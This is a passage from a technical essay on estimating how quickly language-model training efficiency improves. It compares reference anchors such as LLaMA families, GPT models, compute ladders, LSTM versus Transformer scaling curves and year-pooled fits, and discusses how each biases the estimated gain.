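The help would not have to be very large to bring LLaMA 3.1's slope down from 0.19, the average of the two older families, to 0.12. The smallest model would need a boost of about 0.27 units relative to the largest, equivalent to roughly four times its training compute. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) concludes from patchy evidence that distillation can reduce the compute needed for a broad set of abilities several-fold, so a boost of this size is plausible.

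There is less evidence that distillation happened. Ho and colleagues write that, as far as they know, Meta didn't distill the smaller LLaMA 3.1 models, although it did distill the smaller Llama 4 models a year later. Meta's report, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), mentions using the largest model to improve the smaller ones in post-training, the stage that follows the initial training on text. But the LLaMA 3 scores in the table come from models without post-training, and Meta released them while the largest model was still in training. The claim that distillation is the main cause is therefore a conjecture, as is the alternative that the LLaMA 3 recipe helps small models more than large ones.

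I don't think this justifies dropping LLaMA 3.1. Without it, the estimated efficiency gain would fall from about 6x a year to between 4x and 5x. That is closer to earlier estimates, but a surprising result is a poor reason to exclude data. LLaMA 3.1 also has the widest range of compute and comes closest to recent frontier models. Qwen 2.5, the other family from 2024, has the next lowest slope, so whatever is lowering LLaMA 3.1's slope may affect newer families in general. If someone showed that Meta had undercounted the smaller models' compute, it would be better to correct the count than to drop the family.

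### The GPT series as a reference

OpenAI's GPT models are another possible anchor. In *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Epoch AI compares GPT-3, from 2020, with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from August 2025 that used the same amount of training compute and does much better on MMLU. Because compute is equal, the later model's multiplier is how many times more compute a GPT-3-type model would need to reach the same score. Epoch AI estimated this multiplier from the relation between pre-training compute and MMLU scores among GPT models that don't use reasoning, and concluded that efficiency improved by a factor of 2 to 5 a year.

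Over the five years between the models, that range compounds to a total multiplier of about 40 to more than 4,000. The two models have little in common except their compute. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained it on about 300 billion tokens. According to OpenAI, gpt-oss-20b has 20.9 billion parameters but uses 3.6 billion of them for each token. Training compute is roughly six times the parameters in use times the training tokens, so GPT-3's training compute would be enough to train gpt-oss-20b on about 15 trillion tokens.

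The comparison is easy to follow, and its main advantage over the LLaMA families is range. OpenAI raised training compute about a hundredfold with each whole-numbered generation before GPT-5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). But the recipe was not fixed. OpenAI improved its methods from one generation to the next, so the slope of a line through the series includes gains that came from better recipes rather than from compute. Between GPT-3 and GPT-4, training compute grew about 67-fold in just under three years. If recipes improved at the average rate that Ho and colleagues found, the line between the two models would have a slope of about 0.37, more than twice their central value of 0.168. The logarithm of every multiplier would then be less than half as large as it should be, and the estimate of 2 to 5 times a year would be too low.

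There is also a bias in the opposite direction, because gpt-oss-20b is a reasoning model and the reference models are not. It spends extra compute on each answer, which the training total leaves out. Epoch AI estimates that reasoning techniques let a developer reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute. Dividing the total multiplier by ten would lower the yearly range to between 1.3 and 3.2. Whether to make this adjustment depends on the question, since the training methods behind reasoning are a real improvement in the recipe. The GPT comparison therefore suggests that gains of several times a year are realistic, but it can't help decide between the LLaMA slopes.

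The GPT series also stops being a simple reference with GPT-5, which probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but still outperformed it on many tasks, because OpenAI had put its effort into post-training. A line through the two models would show capability falling as training compute rises.

### Reference models trained for the purpose

Researchers can avoid many of these problems by training the reference models themselves. Xiao and colleagues (2025) did this in *Densing Law of LLMs*, although they converted scores into parameters, not compute. They trained a set of small models with one recipe and used them to estimate how many parameters a reference model would need to match another model's benchmark score. Dividing this estimate by the other model's actual parameter count gives its "capability density". The highest density among open models doubled about every 3.5 months, a nearly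 11-fold increase per year.

This figure is not an efficiency gain in the sense used so far, because a developer can raise density by training a small model on more text. For example, LLaMA 3's 8-billion-parameter model scored 66.5% on MMLU. On a line through the smallest and largest LLaMA 2 models, that score corresponds to about 50 billion parameters, so the model is roughly six times as dense as LLaMA 2. The same score corresponds to 6.1 × 10²³ FLOP of training compute, and Meta used 7.2 × 10²³, so the compute multiplier is 0.84. On this one benchmark, LLaMA 3 did much better than LLaMA 2 for its number of parameters and slightly worse for its training compute, because Meta trained it on seven and a half times as much text. Density is more useful to someone who wants to run a model cheaply, since the cost of running a model depends on its size.

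Even with compute on the axis, the growth rate would depend on how the reference models scale. If they all train on the same number of tokens, compute is proportional to parameters, so 11-fold yearly growth in parameters would mean 11-fold growth in reference compute. If the number of tokens grows in proportion to the parameters, compute grows with the square of the parameters, and the same yearly growth would mean a factor of about 120.

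A set of models trained at regularly spaced amounts of compute, often called a ladder, gives a much more reliable estimate of the slope. The researchers know exactly how much compute went into each model, can rule out distillation and can keep the ratio of tokens to parameters constant. They can also train more models over a wider range of compute. If the scatter around the line stays the same, eight evenly spaced models over a thousandfold range give a 95% interval for the slope about six and a half times narrower than four models over a tenfold range. An interval of ±43% would shrink to less than ±7%, which is enough to tell a slope of 0.12 from one of 0.18.

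Using a ladder still leaves open which recipe to choose. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a LessWrong post, compares three model families that their developers trained with fixed recipes and without distillation: Gopher from 2021, and Cerebras-GPT and Pythia from 2023. It reports that the compute needed to reach the same HellaSwag score differs by more than a factor of ten across these families. Each would be a reasonable anchor, but the multipliers calculated for later models could differ by that much depending on which family is used.

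The other drawback is the amount of compute required. The research group EleutherAI built Pythia to study how models change with scale. It has eight sizes from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and the largest took about 2.2 × 10²² FLOP, about a fortieth of the compute for the largest LLaMA 2 model and a three-thousandth of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5. Like the OPT models, the Pythia models score close to chance on MMLU, so a hard benchmark provides almost no information about their slope. To measure recent models without a long extrapolation, a ladder would need a much larger top model, which accounts for most of the total compute. Training eight models over a thousandfold range takes about 1.6 times as much compute as training the largest alone. If the ladder had to reach GPT-4's compute, the total would be about 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, half of the estimate for GPT-5, and the recipe would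 have to stay fixed while other developers improved theirs.

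## Reference recipes that gain differently from scale

The low slope of LLaMA 3.1 could mean that some recipes gain less than others from the same increase in compute. Researchers can test this better with small experiments than with released models, because in an experiment they can change only the recipe. Most of these experiments measure loss instead of a capability score. Loss is the average of −ln p over unseen text, where p is the probability the model gave to each token that came next, so a lower loss means better predictions.

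### Parallel and diverging curves

When a developer scales up one recipe sensibly, its loss L falls with training compute F roughly as

L = E + A × F^(−α)

Here E is the irreducible loss, which even a perfect model would have because text is not fully predictable. The constant A sets the level of the curve, and the exponent α sets how quickly the loss falls. On logarithmic axes, the reducible loss L − E is a straight line. If −ln(L − E) is the capability score, that line is a reference curve with slope k = α.

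Now compare an older recipe, with constants A₁ and α₁, to a newer one with A₂ and α₂. Setting their reducible losses equal and solving for the older recipe's compute gives the newer recipe's multiplier:

multiplier = (A₁/A₂)^(1/α₁) × F^(α₂/α₁ − 1)

where F is the compute spent on the newer recipe. If the exponents are equal, the last factor is 1 and the curves are parallel. With α at 0.09, for example, a recipe that lowers the reducible loss by 6% at every level of compute halves the compute needed, whether the model takes 10¹⁸ or 10²⁵ FLOP. One experiment at any scale is then enough to find the multiplier.

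If the newer recipe has the larger exponent, the curves diverge and its multiplier grows as a power of compute. The change of recipe is then a scale-dependent improvement, so its multiplier is meaningless unless the amount of compute is stated.

Both patterns appear in recent work. *Nested Sparsity for Scalable Pretraining and Continual Learning* (2026) compares a new architecture with a mixture-of-experts model, a network that sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks. Their fitted exponents agree to three digits, and the multiplier stays between 1.13 and 1.29 over four scales with no trend.

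Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026), in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, got diverging curves by making networks deeper partway through training. Their multiplier over a standard network was 1.55 at 10²⁰ FLOP and 1.8 at 1.2 × 10²¹, and they project 2.7 at 10²⁵. To check the fit, they trained a model with eight times the compute of the largest one they had fitted, and its loss matched the prediction.

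Some developers now test for this routinely. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a rule requiring the team to test every change to the pre-training recipe on models of increasing size, to see whether its compute saving persists at larger sizes.

### An LSTM against two Transformers

The largest divergence on record is between the long short-term memory network (LSTM) and the Transformer, the two main architectures in the history of language models. The LSTM, the leading design until 2017, processes text one token at a time and carries a memory forward. The Transformer, which replaced it and is the basis of nearly all current language models, can directly access every earlier token in its context.

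Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained models of many sizes with each of three recipes for *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, cited here in its latest version. Their Modern Transformer uses components that are now standard. Their Retro Transformer uses older versions of four of them: the activation function, the normalization layers, the encoding of word order and the schedule for the learning rate, which controls the size of each training update.

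| Recipe | Parameters | Exponent α | Coefficient A |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 1.6 to 20.5 million | 0.067 | 39.7 |
| Retro Transformer | 1.6 to 29 million | 0.089 | 74.9 |
| Modern Transformer | 1.6 to 29 million | 0.093 | 86.2 |

The team trained all three on the same web text, with 40 training tokens per parameter and sequences of 128 tokens. They tuned the learning rate separately for each architecture. They tried eight rates in short runs at each of 11 sizes, estimated the best rate for each size, and then fitted a curve that predicts the best rate for any size. They set the irreducible loss to 1.9 for every recipe. The final experiments took three days on eight GPUs.

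The LSTM needs 7.9 times as much compute as the Modern Transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, which is 3.4 above the irreducible level, and 29 times as much to reach a loss 2.5 above that level. Between these two points, the Transformer's compute rises about 27-fold, from roughly 10¹⁵ to 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. Extrapolating to the compute budgets of 2017 gives a 77-fold gap.

Even the 29× figure involves some extrapolation. The largest LSTM used about 10¹⁷ FLOP, estimated from its parameters and tokens, but the fitted LSTM curve doesn't reach 2.5 until about 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP.

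The figure for 2017 is plausible. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) estimated the Transformer's advantage at 20 to 50×, using the translation results in the paper that introduced it. Their upper figure comes from a comparison with an ensemble of convolutional networks, so it isn't a direct check on the advantage over the LSTM.

The two Transformers are much closer together. Gundlach and colleagues found that all four newer components combined save only a factor of 1.33. When they removed the components from the Modern Transformer one at a time, the separate savings multiplied to 3.55. Each component apparently works best alongside the others, so removing one loses more than its share of the combined saving. Multiplying savings measured one change at a time can therefore overstate the combined saving, even when all the curves are parallel.

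### Growth of 63% a year, or none

Gundlach and colleagues use these curves to argue that the measured pace of progress can depend entirely on the reference recipe. Their argument has three premises:

1. A developer trains a new mixture-of-experts Transformer every year. The recipe never changes, but the training compute grows exponentially.
2. At every scale, this model needs half the compute of a dense Transformer, which uses all of its parameters for every token.
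3. The dense Transformer has a larger exponent than the LSTM, and both curves stay straight on logarithmic axes up to the scales in question.

Premises 1 and 2 imply that the multiplier against a dense Transformer is 2 every year, so its growth rate is 0%. Together with premise 3, they imply that the multiplier against an LSTM is 2 times a power of compute. Since compute grows exponentially, the LSTM multiplier does too, at about 63% a year in their calculation.

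With exponents of 0.093 and 0.067, that rate corresponds to compute growing about 3.5-fold a year. Every time the developer uses 3.5 times as much compute, someone with LSTMs would need about 5.7 times as much to keep up. Suppose that the first model takes 1 unit of compute and that an LSTM would have needed 100:

| Year | Compute used | Dense Transformer would need | LSTM would need | Multiplier against dense | Multiplier against LSTM |
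|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 100 | 2 | 100 |
| 1 | 3.5 | 7 | 570 | 2 | 163 |
| 2 | 12.3 | 24.5 | 3,250 | 2 | 266 |
| 3 | 42.9 | 85.8 | 18,600 | 2 | 433 |

Nobody invented anything between year 0 and year 3. If the developer had kept compute at 1 unit, neither multiplier would have changed. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, calls this "milking" the one-time switch from LSTMs to Transformers.

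In the example, reaching any given loss takes as much compute in year 3 as in year 0, so the yearly efficiency gain is zero, not 63%, whichever recipe serves as the reference. The multiplier of the best models grows at the same rate as efficiency at a fixed score only if the curves are parallel. If they diverge, only the multiplier's growth rate depends on the reference.

Whether an estimate from historical data mixes them up depends on the method. A commenter on Byrnes's post pointed out that a regression on both time and compute should find no progress if later models are no better than earlier ones trained with the same compute. The commenter added that time and compute are strongly correlated in the historical data, which makes the results very noisy.

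The same effect could occur with the LLaMA anchors if the differences between their slopes are real. If a developer did nothing but scale up the LLaMA 2 recipe (slope 0.20) by a factor of 4.5 a year, its multiplier against LLaMA 3.1 (slope 0.12) would grow 2.7-fold a year. If the developer instead scaled up only the LLaMA 3.1 recipe at the same rate, its multiplier against LLaMA 2 would fall by 45% a year.

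Comparing two new methods through a common reference removes only part of the dependence on that reference. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) measures how much training data a reference method would need to match a new one. Because the result depends strongly on the reference, the paper reports only the ratio between two methods' results. The reference curve's level cancels in this ratio, but its exponent doesn't. If the ratio is calculated for compute instead of data, a 10% reduction in reducible loss corresponds to a factor of 3.1 on the Modern Transformer's curve and 4.8 on the LSTM's.

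### Accounting for 2012 to 2023

If scaling up one old discovery can look like steady progress, some of the measured progress of the past decade may have come about that way. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated their curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for frontier training compute in 2023, and divided the total gain since 2012 into three parts:

| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Share of the log gain |
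|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer, with the sizing rule of 2020 | 352× | 72% |
| Sizing rule of 2020 to that of 2022 | 3.7× | 16% |
| All other changes | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | 3,360× | 100% |

(The paper's abstract gives 6,930× for the total, but the itemized gains multiply to about 3,360×.)

The second row covers how to divide compute between a larger network and more training text. Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 rule puts most of any extra compute into a larger network. Hoffmann and colleagues' 2022 "Chinchilla" rule increases network size and the amount of training text at roughly the same rate.

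Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain from replacing the older rule with Chinchilla's by assuming Chinchilla's loss formula is correct, without training any models. Their expression gives a compute saving of about 1.1× at 10¹⁸ FLOP, 1.2× at 10²⁰ and 3.7× at 1.3 × 10²². The older rule wasted little compute when researchers first adopted it, but wasted much more as they scaled up.

These two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total gain in log terms. The total gain averages 2.1× a year over 11 years, but little of it came from a steady stream of new ideas. An earlier statistical analysis of published models estimated a larger gain, 22,000×, for the same period. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better data, better tokenizers, many smaller innovations or errors in their exponents could explain the 6.5-fold difference.

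The total also depends on the amount of compute. Their frontier is a trend line through many notable models, and it is far below the largest training runs of the time. GPT-4 used roughly 1,600 times as much compute as that frontier. At GPT-4's compute, the fitted curves would make the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM more than ten times larger than it is at the frontier.

Small models have gained far less. At around 10¹⁵ FLOP, multiplying the measured 7.9× by rough estimates from other papers for mixture-of-experts (2×), better datasets (3×) and better tokenizers (1.6×) gives a total gain of only about 76×. Using figures from an earlier version of the paper, Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) puts the efficiency gain by 2025 at 21,400× along the compute frontier and 155× with compute held at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Holding compute fixed lengthens the doubling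 time from about 7 months to about 13.

This difference matters for proposals to cap the size of training runs. Forethought discusses one that would set the limit at 10²⁴ FLOP and also restrict algorithmic research, because the compute needed for a given capability supposedly falls threefold a year. If much of that fall came from scaling up, a cap alone would hold back capabilities for longer than a threefold annual fall would imply. The relevant rate is the one at or below the cap, and a multiplier measured on frontier models as their training compute grows would overstate it.

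### How far the curves can be trusted

Anson Ho, the lead author of the 2025 capability paper, wrote in Epoch AI's newsletter that the experiment supports scale dependence but isn't conclusive. He objected that the models used at most 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the LSTMs less than 10¹⁷, while the conclusions extend to about 10²³ FLOP. The amount of scale dependence might change with scale.

Within the range of the experiments, the curves fit well. Compute accounts for at least 98% of the variance, and the 95% intervals on the exponents are no wider than ±0.001, about 4% of the gap between the LSTM's exponent and the Modern Transformer's. The main source of doubt is whether the lines stay straight and whether the team tuned every model properly, both of which the intervals assume.

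Gundlach and colleagues therefore also varied the exponent gap by 25% in either direction while keeping the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed. The total gain for 2012 to 2023 then ranged from 485× to 35,860×, so 3,360× is an order-of-magnitude estimate at best. Its agreement with the earlier 22,000× to within a factor of ten is only weak evidence that either is right.

The contrast between the two reference recipes is more robust. If an error in the LSTM's exponent changed the gap by 25%, the 63% growth rate against the LSTM would become 39% or 96%. The growth rate against a dense Transformer would still be zero, because it doesn't depend on the LSTM's exponent.

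Experiments at only two scales are even less reliable. Sanderson and colleagues trained models of about 50 and 110 million parameters to test whether the gains from several improvements depend on compute. They had classed layer normalization, rotary position encoding and FlashAttention (a faster way to compute attention) as compute-independent. Together these reduced the compute needed by a factor of 3.5 in the smaller model but only 1.8 in the larger one. Sparse attention and multi-query attention, which they had classed as compute-dependent, slowed learning in the smaller model and made little difference in the larger one.

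Sanderson and colleagues read the results as support for their classification, since the first group helped at both sizes. But by the stricter definition, a gain that halves when the model doubles in size is clearly scale-dependent, even though it shrinks. Each run stopped after 50,000 of the roughly 600,000 steps in full training, so the halving might not last. Two model sizes are also too few to extrapolate either trend.

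Small differences in exponents also matter when the extrapolation is long. Gundlach and colleagues treat the change from the Retro to the Modern Transformer as scale-invariant because the two exponents, 0.089 and 0.093, are so close. If that difference is real, the multiplier would nearly double from 10¹⁶ to 10²² FLOP.

### Whether a better LSTM would close the gap

Researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers but have done little comparable work on LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that more tuning might improve the LSTM's curve. They give the example of stochastic gradient descent, an older optimizer that people long considered hopeless for Transformers until someone found settings that made it nearly competitive.

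Poor tuning wouldn't necessarily affect the argument. If it raised the LSTM's reducible loss by the same percentage at every size, it would change the level A but not the exponent. The 77× would then be too high, but the 63% would still be right. The exponent would be wrong only if the tuning got worse as the LSTM grew.

That is possible, because the LSTM had one layer at every size and only became wider, while the Transformers became both wider and deeper. The team tested two-layer LSTMs, which did worse at all sizes and had an even lower exponent. In another test, dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network during training and was standard in older LSTM recipes, raised the loss from 5.9 to 6.5. These checks rule out the most obvious mistakes but don't cover much deeper LSTMs at much larger scales.

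Other evidence on architecture is mixed. A 2021 study of speech models found a steeper curve for Transformers than for LSTMs, while a 2022 study of machine translation found little difference between Transformers and Transformer-LSTM hybrids. Kaplan and colleagues attributed the Transformer's better scaling to its use of long contexts. Gundlach and colleagues used sequences of only 128 tokens, which gave the Transformer little chance to benefit from long contexts, so the gap they measured might be too small.

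The strongest evidence that a recurrent network can do better comes from *ParaRNN* (2025), which presents a way to train such networks in parallel. *ParaRNN* reports that adapted versions of the LSTM and its close relative, the GRU, are competitive with Transformers at sizes up to 7 billion parameters.

At 400 million parameters and 10.5 billion tokens, the adapted GRU's loss was only about 0.09 higher than the Transformer's. At the same compute, about 2.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues' curves predict a gap of about 0.64 between the LSTM and the Modern Transformer. The comparison is rough because the datasets differ, but a sevenfold difference between the gaps is unlikely to come from the data alone.

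So much of the measured gap probably comes from the rest of the old LSTM recipe, not from recurrence itself. This matters little for the history, since developers before 2017 didn't have the adapted versions. It matters more for choosing an anchor, because "an LSTM" could mean recipes with very different curves. Anyone who uses one as a reference therefore has to specify the whole recipe.

### Mixture-of-experts models may also gain with scale

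The second premise, a constant saving of 2×, comes from other papers, not the team's own experiments. Forethought argues that it is probably wrong and that the advantage of mixture-of-experts models grows with compute. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) gives theoretical conditions under which adding experts mainly changes the constants and not the exponents, so the premise could hold for some designs, but the two largest experimental studies suggest that the saving is not constant.

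Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, trained more than 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters. For a model that uses about 3% of its experts at a time, their fitted formula gives a compute saving over a dense model of about 4.5× at 10²⁰ FLOP and 7× at 10²². They then trained a model with 0.85 billion active parameters on a trillion tokens, and it slightly outperformed a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters trained on the same text. The dense model took about seven times as much compute because it had about seven times as many active parameters.

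*Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts* (Krajewski, Ludziejewski et al., 2024) had earlier estimated a saving of 20× at 10²⁰ FLOP, rising above 40× past 10²⁵. The two studies' estimates at 10²⁰ differ by more than a factor of four, but both found that the saving grows with scale.

These results can be put on the same footing as the 63% by asking how quickly each multiplier would grow if compute rose 3.5-fold a year and nothing else changed:

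| Reference recipe and newer recipe | Source | Growth of the multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM and Modern Transformer | Gundlach and colleagues | 63% a year |
| Dense and mixture-of-experts | Tian and colleagues | 13% a year |
| Dense and mixture-of-experts | Krajewski and colleagues | 8% a year |
| Standard network and one that grows during training | Chen and colleagues | 6% a year |
| Mixture-of-experts and nested sparsity | *Nested Sparsity for Scalable Pretraining and Continual Learning* | 0% |

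Replacing the second premise changes both rates in the original comparison. With Tian and colleagues' estimate, the same series of models would improve by 13% a year against a dense Transformer and by about 94% against an LSTM. With Krajewski and colleagues' estimate, the rates would be 8% and about 80%. The exact figure of 0% is therefore doubtful, but the disagreement between the two references is as large as before.

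The zero also follows easily if the reference is the mixture-of-experts recipe itself, because the multiplier is then 1 at every scale by definition. The argument holds as long as one reference recipe scales like the new models and another scales worse.

Most of the newer effects in the table are modest, so an anchor from the Transformer era probably creates much less apparent progress than an LSTM would, though these effects can add up. The choice of optimizer may also change how much a recipe gains from scale. Gundlach and colleagues found almost no difference in exponent between stochastic gradient descent and AdamW, the usual choice for Transformers. But *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) reports new optimizers whose advantage over AdamW grows with scale and reaches savings of about 40%.

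### Data and newer methods

The experiments also omit many innovations. A commenter on Byrnes's post objected that Gundlach and colleagues tested six, when the field has produced more than 40, including many in recent models from DeepSeek and Moonshot. A co-author replied that the paper deliberately covers only 2012 to mid-2023, the period of the estimate it tries to explain. That is a fair answer for that period, but the 88% share of scale-dependent changes can't be carried over to progress since then.

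The commenter also cited the tenfold difference between Gopher, Cerebras-GPT and Pythia as evidence of large gains at a fixed scale. Byrnes replied that data could explain it, since Gopher learned from a far larger collection of books. The dates are an even bigger problem for the objection, because Gopher is both the most efficient of the three and the oldest. The comparison therefore doesn't show that recipes improved over time.

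Nanochat, a small open project, is a better example of progress at a fixed level. It matches OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks, and training it costs about $73, compared with roughly $43,000 for GPT-2, a reduction of about 600× in seven years. Byrnes guesses, without having checked in detail, that 6× came from cheaper hardware, 2.5× from using the hardware better, 5× from better learning algorithms and 8× from better data. Only the better algorithms and data reduce the number of operations. Together they give 40×, or about 1.7× a year, and none of it can come from scaling up because the target is fixed at GPT-2's level.

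The effect of better data is also the biggest gap in the experiments. Loss on a fixed body of web text captures little of the value of training on textbooks or worked solutions, which can raise benchmark scores considerably. The factor of 3 that Gundlach and colleagues use for datasets comes from other papers. Writing for Epoch AI, Ho thinks data may account for much of recent progress, partly because capabilities improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute. Scale-dependent recipes can't explain such gains, since their benefits appear only with more compute.

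Better data could also change the slope, in either direction. Forethought cites a study that found filtering training data helps at small scales but becomes harmful with enough compute. If that holds generally, a reference recipe with heavily filtered data would have a flatter curve than one with raw data, and models that outscale it would get inflated multipliers.

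## All the models of one year as the anchor

A pooled anchor fits one reference line through every model released in a given year, instead of using a single model family. If a score has a compute equivalent of 10²⁵ FLOP under a 2023 anchor, a typical 2023 developer would have needed that much training compute to reach it.

The main advantage of using all the models of one year is the amount of data. A LLaMA family has three or four models, which can leave its slope uncertain by about ±40%. When Ho and colleagues pooled every model with a compute estimate in their 2025 paper, the 95% interval for the slope ran from 0.19 to 0.24, or about ±11%. A single year has fewer models, but with a fifth as many over the same range of compute, the interval would be about ±25%, still narrower than for one family. A pool also covers a wider range of compute than most families, and one developer's unusual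 choices, such as undisclosed distillation, have little influence on the line.

However, the interval measures only random scatter. The models in a pool have different training recipes, and if the recipes vary systematically with compute, the slope will be wrong no matter how many models the pool includes.

### How recipe quality gets into the slope

Suppose that every recipe has the same true slope k, but each model has its own level b, which is higher for a better recipe. A least-squares line through the pool then has the slope

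pooled slope = k + Cov(b, ln F) / Var(ln F)

The added term is positive if models with more compute also tend to have better recipes, and negative if they tend to have worse ones. A slope that is too high makes the growth of compute equivalents too low, and a slope that is too low makes it too high.

Pooling several years makes the term positive, because training compute grows and recipes improve over time. We can illustrate how large the effect can be by assuming a true slope of 0.168, recipes that improve by 0.297 units a year and typical training compute that grows by a factor of 4.5 a year. We also assume that release dates are evenly spread and that compute at any one date varies around the typical value by a factor of about 7 (a standard deviation of 2 in ln F).

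| Models in the pool | Pooled slope | Frontier rising 0.55 units a year |
|---|---|---|
| One recipe | 0.168 | 26× a year |
| One year | 0.177 | 22× a year |
| Three years | 0.227 | 11× a year |
| Five years | 0.275 | 7× a year |

Restricting the pool to one year removes nearly all of this bias, but developers also use different recipes at the same date. If the best-funded labs also have the best researchers and data, the slope is again too high. For example, if models with ten times the compute have recipes half a year ahead, the slope rises from 0.168 to 0.233 and the frontier's estimated growth falls from 26-fold to 11-fold a year.

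Distillation has the opposite effect because it mostly helps small models. If each tenfold reduction in training compute comes with a gain from distillation equivalent to doubling compute, the slope falls to 0.117 and estimated growth rises to about 110 times a year. A one-year pool can therefore be as misleading as a five-year pool, and the direction of its error is harder to determine.

Outsiders have to estimate the compute of most commercial models, and random errors in ln F also pull the fitted slope toward zero. With the spread assumed above, errors of about a factor of two would lower the slope from 0.168 to 0.150.

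A little over half of the models in the 2025 dataset are "notable" by Epoch AI's criteria. A model that cost more than a million dollars to train qualifies on cost alone, while a cheaper one needs many citations, many users, a record score or some other historical importance. The small models in the dataset are therefore likely to be better than most small models, which raises the left end of the line.

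| Feature of the pool | Slope k | Yearly growth |
|---|---|---|
| Several years together | Too high | Too low |
| Better recipes at labs with more compute | Too high | Too low |
| Small models distilled from large ones | Too low | Too high |
| Random errors in compute estimates | Too low | Too high |
| Only outstanding small models included | Too low | Too high |

### The slope through all models

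Ho and colleagues got a slope of 0.22 from their full pool, compared with an average of 0.168 within the LLaMA families. They expected the full-pool slope to be higher, since the pool mixes models from different years. The full-pool slope implies an efficiency gain of 2.7 times a year at the capability frontier (95% interval 1.1 to 6.5), compared with 6 times for the family average. At the efficiency frontier, the gain is 3.5 times a year (2.6 to 4.8) instead of 9.

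They also ran a regression that included each model's release date, so that general improvement over time would not be attributed to compute. In this regression, capability at fixed compute rose by 0.37 units a year, and efficiency improved about 20-fold a year (interval 7 to 40). Those two figures imply a slope of about 0.12, since exp(0.37/0.12) is roughly 20. Adding the release date therefore cuts the pooled slope nearly in half, to about the same value as for LLaMA 3.1.

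If 0.168 is the true slope, a slope of 0.12 means that among models of the same date, those with ten times the compute have multipliers about half as high. Distillation, errors in the compute estimates and the selection of small models would all have this effect. Ho and colleagues caution that release date and compute are probably too strongly correlated for a regression to separate their effects well.

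They also made a check that needs no slope, by grouping models that had used nearly the same amount of compute and measuring how quickly the best score in each group rose. The median rise was about 0.4 units a year. At the efficiency frontier, which is the closest comparison, the pooled slope of 0.22 implies a rise of 0.27 units a year and the family average implies about 0.37. This suggests that 0.22 is too high, but the evidence is weak because each group had only 3 to 10 models and the results ranged from 0.1 to 1.6.

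### The average and the upper edge

A least-squares line describes the average model of its year, including carelessly trained and experimental ones, while a curve along the upper edge describes the capability that the best developers could get from a given amount of compute.

If the edge is parallel to the average line, switching to it changes only the size of the multipliers. Suppose recipe quality within a year follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.15 units. The level that 98% of models fall below is then 0.31 units above the average, and at a slope of 0.168 every multiplier is about one-sixth as large. A multiplier "compared with 2024 models" can therefore differ greatly depending on whether the reference is the average or the edge, even if everyone agrees on the slope.

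The largest study of the upper edge is by Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*. They wanted to tell developers what score they could expect from a given pre-training budget after good post-training. They used about 5,000 existing evaluations, mostly from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open-weight models, and evaluated another 2,400 models themselves. For each of six benchmarks, they fitted the curve

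attainable score = y₀ + L × σ(a + βz)

where z is the base-10 logarithm of the base model's pre-training compute, y₀ is the lowest score on the curve and L is the height of the S-shape above it. They chose the curve so that about 98% of models at each level of compute would score below it. To do this, they used a penalty that counts a model above the curve 49 times as heavily as one equally far below it.

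Zhang and colleagues didn't use the highest score at each level of compute because it tends to rise simply when more people submit models, and a single odd model can determine it. For example, one version of Llama 3.2 1B, with "Benchmaxx" in its name, scored 48% on MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems, while the next best model built on the same base scored 8%.

At 10²⁴ FLOP, the fitted edge is at 54% on MATH Level 5, 56% on MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) and 83% on IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions. Under this anchor, any model that scores 54% on MATH Level 5 has a compute equivalent of 10²⁴ FLOP on that benchmark.

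### How far the edge moved

To test whether the curve holds for later models, Zhang and colleagues divided the leaderboard models into four periods, the first running up to June 2024 and the others covering the three quarters to March 2025. They fitted the curve to one period and measured the share of models from the next period that fell below it. On four benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro and the science test GPQA, that share stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. On MATH Level 5 and, to a lesser extent, IFEval, more of the newer models than expected scored above the old curve.

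This is weak evidence against rapid efficiency gains on the four stable benchmarks, because the test is not very sensitive. The share of newer models below the older curve can't exceed 100%, so the result only means that the share was at least 96%. With the spread of 0.15 units assumed earlier, recipes could improve by 0.045 units a quarter before the share dropped to 96%. That is 0.18 units a year, or about a threefold efficiency gain a year.

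Many of the "new" models in each period were also new versions of old ones. Llama 3 8B, which Meta released in April 2024, was the base for 167, 113, 156 and 197 leaderboard models in the four periods. Mistral 7B was the base for another 288 in total. For these models, the test compares one round of post-training with the next and doesn't measure improvements in pre-training.

The 2,400 additional models are a better test, because they run to March 2026 and include new families such as Qwen3, Gemma 3 and gpt-oss. The old edge still lay above the best of them on most benchmarks, again with MATH Level 5 as the main exception. This may be partly because developers of open models often train small networks on far more text than is compute-efficient, as Meta did with LLaMA 3. An edge fitted to such models can stay the same even while the best available training recipe improves.

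On MATH Level 5, the edge rose mainly among models trained with a lot of compute and hardly at all among smaller ones. This made the curve steeper as well as higher, so the choice of year changes both its slope and its level.

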